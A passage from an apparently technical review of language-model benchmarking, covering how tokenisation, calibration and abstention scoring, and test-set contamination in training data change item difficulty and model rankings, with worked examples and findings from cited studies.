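Their own tests of released models make this hard to accept. The Qwen 3 tokeniser had a drop of 0.26 in their experiment, but the released Qwen 3 base models had drops of only 0.11 to 0.17. That improvement is about as large as the range between the 14 tokenisers. The released models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but much longer training is an obvious possibility. Models may learn to process awkward tokens better if those tokens appear often enough in training. Styled letters remained difficult, though, with an average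 drop of 0.46 across the released models.

The models were also trained on equal numbers of tokens, and therefore on different amounts of text, from 100 gigabytes for ByT5 to 477 for XGLM. To check whether this mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on the same text. The Comma tokeniser had earlier looked better than the Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 tokenisers, with a drop of 0.22 against 0.26 for each of the others. When the text was the same, the drops for all four were between 0.23 and 0.25. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that tokenisation makes particular kinds of item harder or easier, but little evidence for an overall ranking of tokenisers.

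### Numbers

Digit grouping plausibly affects how hard arithmetic is for a model. To add 1337 and 85, a model has to add the 7 and the 5 first. These are the last tokens of the two numbers if each digit is its own token, but if the tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, the last tokens are "7" and "85", and the columns no longer line up. Writing the first number as "1,337" changes its groups from "133" and "7" to "1" and "337", with a comma between them, but it only adds one token for a model that reads single digits. The same edit could therefore change an item's difficulty more for one model than for another.

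The *TokSuite* results neither confirm nor rule this out. Translating simple arithmetic questions from English into Farsi caused a drop of 0.53 with the Gemma 2 tokeniser but only 0.07 with Aya's, although both split numbers into single digits. The drop was 0.18 with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, which groups digits in threes. Digit grouping can't explain this order, so the surrounding words probably matter more. There were only about 20 questions, and the drop of 0.53 amounts to about nine of them.

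Spelling numbers out in English, as in "fifteen" for "15", lowered accuracy for all 14 tokenisers, with drops of between 0.28 and 0.41. This shows that the models relied on the familiar form of a number, but not which way of splitting digits works best. Sums with larger numbers would test that better, because numbers of one or two digits always fit in a single group of three. Altıntaş and colleagues left out harder maths because models of this size performed too inconsistently on it.

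### Languages cut into many pieces

The differences between tokenisers are much larger outside English. Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, ran 24 tokenisers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. The table gives the number of tokens each tokeniser needs per character, relative to English:

| Tokeniser | Hindi | Chinese | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 14.9 |
| Llama 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
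| Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

These figures overstate how many tokens Chinese needs, because a single Chinese character may be a whole word. Altıntaş and colleagues compared translations of the same sentences and found that the Qwen 3 tokeniser used only 2% more tokens for Chinese than for English. It used 2.6 times as many tokens for Farsi as for English, while XGLM's tokeniser used 1.2 times as many.

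Chiu found no significant link between tokenisation and English benchmark scores across 22 models. This is unsurprising, since the tokenisers hardly differ in English, averaging between 1.4 and 1.7 tokens per word. But on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro in which models reason in writing, scores were higher where the tokeniser kept more words whole. The correlation across seven models and 11 languages was 0.48 after allowing for model size.

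Chiu then looked at five sizes of Qwen2.5, which share a tokeniser and a training mixture. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 34.9 points in English, where 64% of words are single tokens, and by 25.8 points in Hindi, where only 4% are. Across the 11 languages, the rank correlation between the share of single-token words and this gain was 0.91.

The experiment that Chiu calls controlled holds the wrong variable constant. All five models use the same tokeniser, so the comparison is between languages, and English differs from Hindi in much more than tokenisation. If a developer collects a lot of English text, the tokeniser will probably keep more English words whole and the model will also do better in English, even if keeping words whole doesn't affect the model's performance. Chiu tries to adjust for the amount of training text in each language, using the number of Wikipedia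 articles as a stand-in, and the correlation falls to 0.78. As Chiu acknowledges, article counts are a crude substitute for the real training mixture. Altıntaş and colleagues fixed each language's share of the training tokens and found no significant link between this kind of tokenisation measure and their models' results.

Dhar and colleagues found that many items became harder or easier in another language. Tokenisation may help explain this, but so may translation errors and the amount of training text.

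Tokenisation affects scores more directly when models write out their answers, because testers often limit a reply to a fixed number of tokens. By Chiu's figures, 1,000 tokens hold roughly 2,900 characters of Hindi with the Gemma 2 tokeniser but only about 1,300 with Qwen2.5's. Even a strong model can lose a point because it reaches the limit before giving its answer.

### Longer answers and predictive similarity

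Tokenisation should also affect predictive similarity, because the measure averages a model's next-token predictions over all the tokens of the correct answer. Later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict. After "D", "ih" and "yd", for example, "rogen" is almost certain. A tokeniser that splits answers into more pieces adds more of these easy predictions to the average, so the first prediction, which depends most on the question, counts for less. This effect is inferred from the formula, and nobody has measured it.

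Suppose two questions have the same correct answer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 after the first question and 0.2 after the second. The remaining probability goes to one rival answer. If each answer is a single token, the divergence between the items is 0.83. If another tokeniser splits the correct answer into four tokens, and the last three are certain after both questions, only the first token contributes to the divergence. Averaged over the four tokens, the divergence falls to 0.21. The items now look more alike, although the model gives each answer the same probability as before.

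When two questions have different correct answers, splitting the answers into more tokens has the opposite effect and raises the divergence. Suppose the model is evenly split between the same two answers after each question, but a different one is correct each time. If each answer is a single token, the divergence is zero. If each answer is four tokens, the program feeds in a different correct answer for each question, so the later predictions differ sharply. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each later token of the correct answer and 0.01 to the corresponding token of the other answer, the divergence is 3.38.

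Finer tokenisation therefore reduces the divergence between items with the same answer and increases it between items with different answers, so the groups depend more on the answer key. The measure divides by the median divergence, which would cancel a change that affected every pair equally, but it can't cancel changes in opposite directions. These effects don't apply to single-letter answers.

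Using only the prediction for the first token would avoid the problem with later tokens, but the first token may not identify the answer. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the first token of "Dihydrogen" is "D", which could begin thousands of other answers.

The size of these effects on a real benchmark is unknown, but they could be tested directly with the 14 *TokSuite* models, which are public. A researcher could compute the item similarities for each model, then compare how closely they match across the 14 models with how closely they match across the three Llama runs, which differ only in their random starting values.

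## How confidence and calibration change the reading of an item

A model's confidence in its answers does not affect its score on some tests, but on others it can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Measuring calibration

The calibration error in the earlier comparison of answer tokens is usually called expected calibration error (ECE). As a formula, it is

ECE = Σ (share of all answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

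Suppose a model answers 100 items. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%). It is 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The model's average confidence (78%) is only 4 points above its accuracy (74%), because its underconfidence on the second group partly offsets its overconfidence on the first. ECE is higher because it averages the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction.

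Sharpness is how concentrated a model's probabilities are, whether or not the concentration is justified. A model that gives each of four options 25% and picks one at random is perfectly calibrated but not sharp at all. A model that is certain of every answer and right on 60% of them is as sharp as possible but has an ECE of 40 points.

### When confidence changes the recorded answer

When a model's answer is the option letter it gives the highest probability, its confidence can change without affecting its accuracy, as long as the letters stay in the same order. In the plant example, squaring the four letters' probabilities (0.31, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.02) and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises B's share from 0.51 to 0.63, but B is the model's answer either way. Researchers use this kind of operation, called temperature scaling, to correct calibration. They choose one power using items with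 known answers, raise all of the model's probabilities to that power, and rescale.

This no longer holds when options have several tokens, because the model makes a separate prediction for each token. Suppose each prediction is a choice between two tokens, and we square and rescale each one:

| | First token | Second token | Whole option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Option Y | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
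| Option X, sharpened | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Option Y, sharpened | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

Y wins before the sharpening and X wins after it, even though the more probable token at each step is the same as before.

Confidence also matters when the score is computed from probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. If two models each get 70% of the items right, one that is always 70% confident scores 0.21, and one that is always 99% confident scores 0.29.

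### Equal scores that vary by different amounts

When models write out their answers and choose tokens partly at random, sharpness affects repeatability. Take two models that both average 50% on 100 items. The first has a 50% chance of passing every item. The second always passes the same 50 items and always fails the rest. If p is a model's chance of passing an item, and the items' outcomes are independent, the number of items it passes has a standard deviation of

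√(Σ p(1 − p)), summed over the items.

For the first model, this is √(100 × 0.25) = 5 items, so its score typically varies by about 5 points between runs. For the second, every term is zero, so the score never changes.

The second model's score is repeatable, but the model may be badly calibrated. If we take the consistency of its answers as its confidence, it has 100% confidence on every item but only 50% accuracy, so its ECE is 50 points. By the same measure, the first model's ECE is zero. The second model's steady score also doesn't tell us more about how it would do on other questions. With 100 new, unrelated items of the same kind, both scores would vary by about 5 points, because the second model's result depends on how many of the new items it can pass. Averaging 25 runs on the original items would cut the first model's variation to 1 point, but it wouldn't reduce the second model's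 uncertainty on new items.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, under 24 conditions that varied the wording, the worked examples, the sampling temperature and the amount of noise in the text. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model gave the same answer under all 24 conditions on 78% of the items, and the smaller one on 56%.

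This test measures repeatability and format stability together, and it counts a model as consistent even if the model gives the same wrong answer 24 times. Large gaps in consistency between equally accurate models seem to be uncommon, since accuracy accounted for 92% of the variation in consistency across models and datasets. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and consistent on 81% to 94% of the items. If each answer had been right or wrong independently of the others, with the same accuracy, they would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%. Their errors were concentrated on a few items, as with the second model in the example.

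### What post-training does to confidence

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In 2023, OpenAI published plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in newer open models on MMLU:

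| | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Gemma 3 4B was wrong on about 42% of the questions after post-training, and its ECE was also about 42 points, so it must have been nearly certain of almost every answer. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but an error this large is possible only if it covers the chosen option alone.)

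The post-trained figures come from prompts in chat format. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the post-trained models the same plain prompt as the base models, their ECE was still 13.1 points higher on average than that of the base models. The chat format added only another 2.7 points.

Much of this damage may be simple sharpening. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In preference training, where a model learns from comparisons between answers, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Moon then corrected each model with temperature scaling, which makes a single adjustment for the whole model. This undid nearly all of the change, leaving calibration error after preference training within about 1.5 points of its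 level before.

Post-training can improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's own confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy. Base models aren't always well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration even in base models with under a billion parameters, but systematic underconfidence in base models that reasoned step by step.

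When a model returns only text, testers often ask it how confident it is, and the figure it gives depends on how they ask. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as something the user had written. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on the method of asking.

### Effects on item similarity

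Predictive similarity uses a model's whole distribution of probabilities, so we might expect a change in confidence to alter which items look alike. A uniform change has surprisingly little effect. The three items in the earlier example had the distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Raising every probability to the power ½ and rescaling gives (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) and (0.20, 0.28, 0.52). The model is now much less confident, but the similarities are the same to two decimal places:

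| Pair | Original | All three flattened | Only item 2 sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Items 2 and 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Flattening shrinks all three divergences to about 27% of their original size, and dividing by the median removes this common factor. Strong sharpening, by cubing the original probabilities, also has little effect here and gives similarities of 0.99, 0.34 and 0.37. The cancellation is only approximate, and it is less certain for answers of several tokens, where the measure averages many separate predictions.

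In the last column, the model is overconfident only on item 2's topic. Squaring and rescaling that item's probabilities gives (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Item 3, which was closer to item 2, is now closer to item 1. A model that is overconfident about law but not about chemistry could therefore end up with different groups of items from an evenly calibrated model with the same knowledge.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked how much the similarities depend on the details of their formula. One variant kept only the 50 most probable tokens for each item. Another used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, so a token with almost no probability in one of them can't dominate the result. Across 18 benchmarks, the rank correlation with the original similarities ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 for the first variant and from 0.92 to 0.99 for the second.

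Uzunoğlu and colleagues interpret the high agreement partly as robustness to calibration noise. But the check used one model, OLMo 2 7B, and all three versions of the formula started from the same probabilities. It mainly shows that the most probable tokens determine the similarities, and it can't show what would happen if the model's confidence changed. A better test would compare the base and post-trained versions of the same model, which they have for four of their five families. Gemma 3 would be the most interesting case because its models agreed least about which items are alike and post-training badly damaged the calibration of Gemma 3 4B, though the two results may be unrelated.

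### Scoring that allows "I don't know"

Under ordinary scoring, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

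p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

Calibration affects the score directly when a benchmark penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining scores 0, so that answering is worthwhile only above a confidence threshold of 0.75. Two models each have a 60% chance of answering an item correctly. A model that estimates its chance at 60% declines and gets 0. A model that estimates it at 90% answers, and its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The second model's expected score is lower only because it is overconfident.

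Over a whole benchmark, the penalty can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models on 100 items:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Often declines | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 40 | 10 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report a reversal in the ranking of two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the questions included the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. Its original score was lower partly because it was reluctant to guess,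 so some items it could have answered looked too hard for it.

Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero and would have done better by always answering "I don't know". The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline when the answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring but improved the score under every stated penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a useful change.

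A negative score can mean that a model misjudges its chances or that it fails to apply the rule. Moon tried to separate these failures in 12 versions of the four small open models. Without further instructions, they declined 24% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 and only 19% at 0.9, although a model following the rule should never decline less at a higher threshold. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised these figures to 93% and 92%, a far larger effect than that of the threshold. Larger models may do better. OLMo 2 32B, for example, scored well above zero at a threshold of 0.75 without the extra line.

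Testers can apply the threshold themselves instead of relying on the model to follow the rule. Moon had each model answer every question, asked it whether its answer was correct, and used the probability of the reply as its confidence. After correcting these probabilities using questions with known answers, Moon kept only the answers above the threshold. As it should, the share kept fell as the threshold rose, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

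But the correction didn't always carry over to other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from well-known to obscure subjects, the models kept 29% of their answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if they had declined everything. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious. So even for one model, the same stated confidence can mean different chances of being right on different kinds of item.

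## How training exposure makes some items easier for some models

Language models learn from so much text that some of it probably bears on any public benchmark. Before a model meets the question about which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, it may have seen any of these:

| Kind of exposure | What was in the training data | What becomes easier | Is the higher score deserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
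| Exact item | A web page with the question, its options and the answer | Mainly that item | No |
| Near copy | "Name the gas that leaves absorb in sunlight", with the answer | That item and others like it | It depends on what the benchmark is for |
| Subject matter | A biology textbook | Items about plants | Yes |
| Task format | Thousands of lettered questions on other subjects | All lettered items | Only if the benchmark is meant to test this skill |

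Near copies of test questions are harder to judge because their effect depends on what the question is meant to test. A model that learned a fact about carbon dioxide from a reworded question has still learned it, and a biology test should give it credit. But a maths problem is usually meant to test reasoning, and a model that has seen a reworded version may only need to recall the solution.

### What exposure adds to a score

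Suppose two models would both get 60% on items they had never met. One of them met 20% of the benchmark's items in training and gets 95% of those right. Its score is 0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × 60, or 67%. The gain is

share of items exposed × (accuracy on exposed items − accuracy on the same items without exposure)

which here is 0.20 × 35, or 7 points. A weaker model that would otherwise get 20% gains 15 points if it remembers the items equally well, while a model that would get 94% anyway gains only 0.2.

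Exposure raises the odds of a correct answer from 1.5:1 to 19:1, which in item response theory makes the exposed items about 2.5 units easier for this model than for the other one. Rerunning the test won't reveal this, because the model will score about 67% again. A breakdown by subject may not reveal it either, because if the exposed items are spread evenly over chemistry and law, the model will score about 67% in both.

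For this model, the exposed items can form their own group. The model tends to pass them whether they are about chemistry or law, and it may start failing them together if a tester rewords them. Grouping items by predictive similarity might still miss this group, because when a model is sure of its answers, this method tends to sort the items by which answer is correct.

### Test items planted in training data

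Planting test items in the training data is the cleanest way to measure the effect of exposure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on ordinary text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set and its solutions. With up to about 10 copies, the models' written answers were hardly better than those of models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum.

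The models had memorised the text and learned no usable maths. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, accuracy fell to about zero. The models were too small to do competition maths anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how a capable model would combine memory with reasoning.

A hundred copies is also a very large amount. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model read about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. But even with a single copy, most of the models predicted the reference solutions better than the researchers estimate a clean model could with unlimited computing power. That estimate extrapolates a fitted curve to infinity, so it is less certain than the measured scores.

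A small effect on probabilities matters more under likelihood scoring, where the correct option only has to become more probable than the others. To write out a memorised solution, a model has to reproduce every token. If it picks the memorised token 99.4% of the time, it has a 55% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution but only a 9% chance of reproducing a 400-token one. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their largest model with 316 copies. Sampling at a temperature of 1, instead of always taking the most probable token, cut its accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens.

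Memorisation of test items can fade as training continues. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes an experiment that trained small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on a further 25 billion tokens, with five copies of test items from GSM8K and MBPP (a set of basic Python exercises) included early on. The models' scores spiked and then gradually came back down. Two models trained on the same test items may therefore retain different amounts of them, depending on the data they were trained on afterwards.

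### Near copies that filters miss

Developers usually check their training data for test items by searching for long runs of matching words. This misses texts that pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They found duplicates of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and of every MBPP problem. All the standard filters they tried, combined, removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

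The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One of the matched items asks for a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise that appears many times in any large collection of Python code. Having seen such an ordinary exercise before isn't cheating, because a near copy of it hardly differs from the subject matter.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. These are the gains in percentage points:

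| | Half with duplicates in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (puzzles in story form), exact or reworded | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids), exact | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP, exact | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP, reworded | 2 | 7 |

Training on some of a benchmark's items clearly helps models answer the rest. The models did not generally improve on related benchmarks, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect shallow generalisation. They acknowledge that two of these related benchmarks are poor controls. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the one used for MuSR, and the one used for ZebraLogic contains science questions.

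They also estimated that about 4 in 10,000 real training items are duplicates, and found that training on reworded MuSR puzzles at that rate still raised scores on the other MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. However, they found no duplicates of MuSR itself when they searched Olmo 3's data, so there is no sign that its original MuSR score was inflated in this way.

In the worked example, if exposure to 20% of the items also raises accuracy on the remaining 80%, the true gain is more than 7 points, and comparing exposed with unexposed items will underestimate it.

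### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 problems

The best-known case of unequal exposure involves the Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first 60% of each problem and had them continue the text. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
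|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably could not do this on more than half of MATH-500 unless it had seen the problems in training. The two AIME rows are a useful comparison because the 2025 exam is a newer version of the same competition. When shown only 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems but only 2% of the LiveMathBench ones. Llama did so for 2.4% and 1%, respectively.

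Completion rates depend on how much of the problem is shown. When shown 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, all three models completed between 10% and 17% of the problems exactly, presumably because the end of a problem is often predictable. A model's completion rate should therefore be compared with its rate on problems it can't have seen before. The two Qwen models also differ a lot, so exposure varies even within one model family.

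A second finding about Qwen2.5 is more disputed. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. *Spurious Rewards* reports that this training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded, and by 21.4 points when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about maths, and they did not help Llama in the same way.

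Wu and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers, which training makes easier to retrieve. They tested this explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that training with incorrect rewards activated memorised answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weaker signs in Qwen3-8B, and none in the Llama and OLMo models it tested.

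*Spurious Rewards* proposes instead that the training algorithm amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. One such habit is writing code while reasoning, which is associated with higher accuracy in these models. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. The arithmetic test can't fully distinguish between the two explanations, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than novelty.

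Format also explains part of the gain. The official chat template, a fixed wrapper of text around each question, greatly lowered the original model's score, and much of the improvement under random rewards only restored the score it had reached without the template. The completed fragments are still strong evidence that Qwen2.5 saw the test in training, but the gains from random rewards are much weaker evidence of how much its original score was inflated.

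### Coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks are especially vulnerable to training exposure because many of them use real bugs from public software projects, where the fixes are also public. For SWE-bench Verified, the most prominent of these benchmarks, *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculates the ten best published results after removing tasks that the models appear to have seen in training. The share of bugs fixed fell by up to 11.8%, which would lower a score of 75% to about 66%. On Multi-SWE-bench, where the leading entries used older models, the share fell by up to 55.9%.

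The drop on SWE-bench Verified was less than 10% for bugs that take a person up to an hour to fix and more than 20% for those that take one to four hours. This fits the formula, since memory helps most on bugs the model would otherwise fail to fix. The effect is also tied to the model, since different agent programs using the same underlying model on Multi-SWE-bench had relative drops within 3.3 percentage points of one another.

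These figures depend on identifying the exposed tasks correctly, and exposed tasks may also be easier for other reasons. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items tend to be short and formulaic and are more likely to appear repeatedly online. It proposes comparing exposed items only with unexposed items that are equally hard for a panel of models known not to have been trained on any of them.

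*SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination, and that Anthropic screened several such benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas* also checked its own tasks by comparing the lines of code that models added with those in the original repair. In one group of tasks, the average overlap was 0.08 to 0.11, where 1 means identical sets of lines. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain most successes, but a model could still remember where the bug was or how to fix it.

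Exposure may no longer make much difference to how the top models rank. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that frontier systems now solve almost every task in its repaired benchmark. The benchmark's rules prevent a model from looking up a published fix during the test, but they can't stop it from using one it learned in training, so it's unclear how much of these high scores came from memory.

### Why exposure is hard to detect

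Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's training data because it is public. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer exposure from a model's behaviour unless the developer publishes how much that data overlaps with the test.

One way to detect training exposure is to measure the probability a model assigns to a text, which should be higher if the model was trained on it. But simple or conventional text can also get a high probability. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a survey which found that such methods can do no better than random guessing on pre-training data. They also can't be used on models that return only text.

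Completing fragments needs only text. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) applies the idea to SWE-bench Verified. Experts reveal a bug's description one piece at a time and check whether the model mentions details it hasn't been given yet. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports an earlier finding of this kind, that models recalled the relevant file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark. A model can reach that 53% by guessing from conventions or by knowing a project in general.

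*Cross-Context Verification* gives a model the same problem in separate sessions, on the reasoning that a memorised solution will come out the same each time and an independently worked one will vary. But a model that is very sure how to solve an easy problem may also write nearly the same solution every time, so similar solutions don't always indicate memorisation.

Auditors can also compare a model's results on original and altered items. *CleanScore* reanalysed 74 versions of Llama 2 7B trained on known material. Its estimate of inflation clearly separated versions trained on the test set (+0.187) from those trained only on the legitimate training questions (−0.012). But the estimate was −0.091 for versions trained on paraphrases of the test, so an auditor relying on it would have cleared them. It was presumably negative because these versions did better on reworded items than on the originals.

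Whether an audit finds contamination also depends on which items the auditor checks. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes the share of a benchmark that a model trained on from the share of the audited sample that it trained on. If a model had memorised only one published chapter of a benchmark, an audit of the other chapters would find nothing.

### Familiarity with ordinary text

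Training is supposed to expose models to subject matter, but that exposure still makes difficulty depend on the model. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this exposure with 32 models and 88 benchmarks. They took passages from a large open collection of web text and recorded each model's perplexity on each token. Perplexity is lower for more familiar text. For each benchmark, they kept roughly the 1% of tokens whose perplexity was most strongly related to the models' scores. From these, they built a small set that together predicted the scores, adding one token at a time until the fit no longer improved enough to justify another. They call this set the benchmark's signature.

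Two benchmarks have similar signatures if their tokens are familiar to the same models. The average correlation between signatures was 0.285 for benchmarks meant to test the same kind of ability and 0.087 for the others. Coding overlapped least with other abilities, possibly because models learn it from specialised text. The models' actual scores followed a different pattern, with correlations of around 0.8 between benchmarks from the same collection or with the same question format. Model rankings on MMLU's history questions were more similar to those on its chemistry questions than to those on a different history test.

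The signatures may be partly due to luck. With 32 models and a billion unrelated tokens to choose from, the best token would have a correlation of about 0.8 with any set of scores by chance. Neighbouring tokens are related, which reduces the problem, but the main test of a signature is whether it predicts the scores of models that weren't used to choose it. Noise would also pull the correlations between signatures towards zero, so the low correlations don't prove that the benchmarks test separate abilities. The finding about question format is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the signatures.

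### Learning the format

A model can know a fact long before it can use that fact in a multiple-choice test. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a set of facts through training. The model could typically complete a sentence with the fact after 70,000 training steps, answer an open question about it after 85,000, and pick it from a list of options after 99,000. It could judge whether a statement of the fact was true only much later.

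Gu and colleagues saw the same delay in OLMo 7B. They tested it on MMLU both with lettered options and in "cloze" form, which leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities of their full wording. Early in training, the model did better than chance only in the cloze form. After about 400 billion tokens, it began to master the lettered form and then scored higher on it than on the cloze form.

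Testers don't always make clear which form they used when they publish scores. On one leaderboard, which used the cloze form for the harder ARC questions, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. In Meta's own results, which used letters, the same models scored 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points instead of less than one. Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model both ways and reporting the better result. This is fair to models that haven't learned the lettered format, but two scores in the same column may then come from different tasks.

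Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, investigated how much of the progress between generations of models comes from this kind of preparation. They took 56 base models and split them by whether their training took place before or after November 2023, when developers had begun to mention adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pre-training. Then they fitted the formula

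accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

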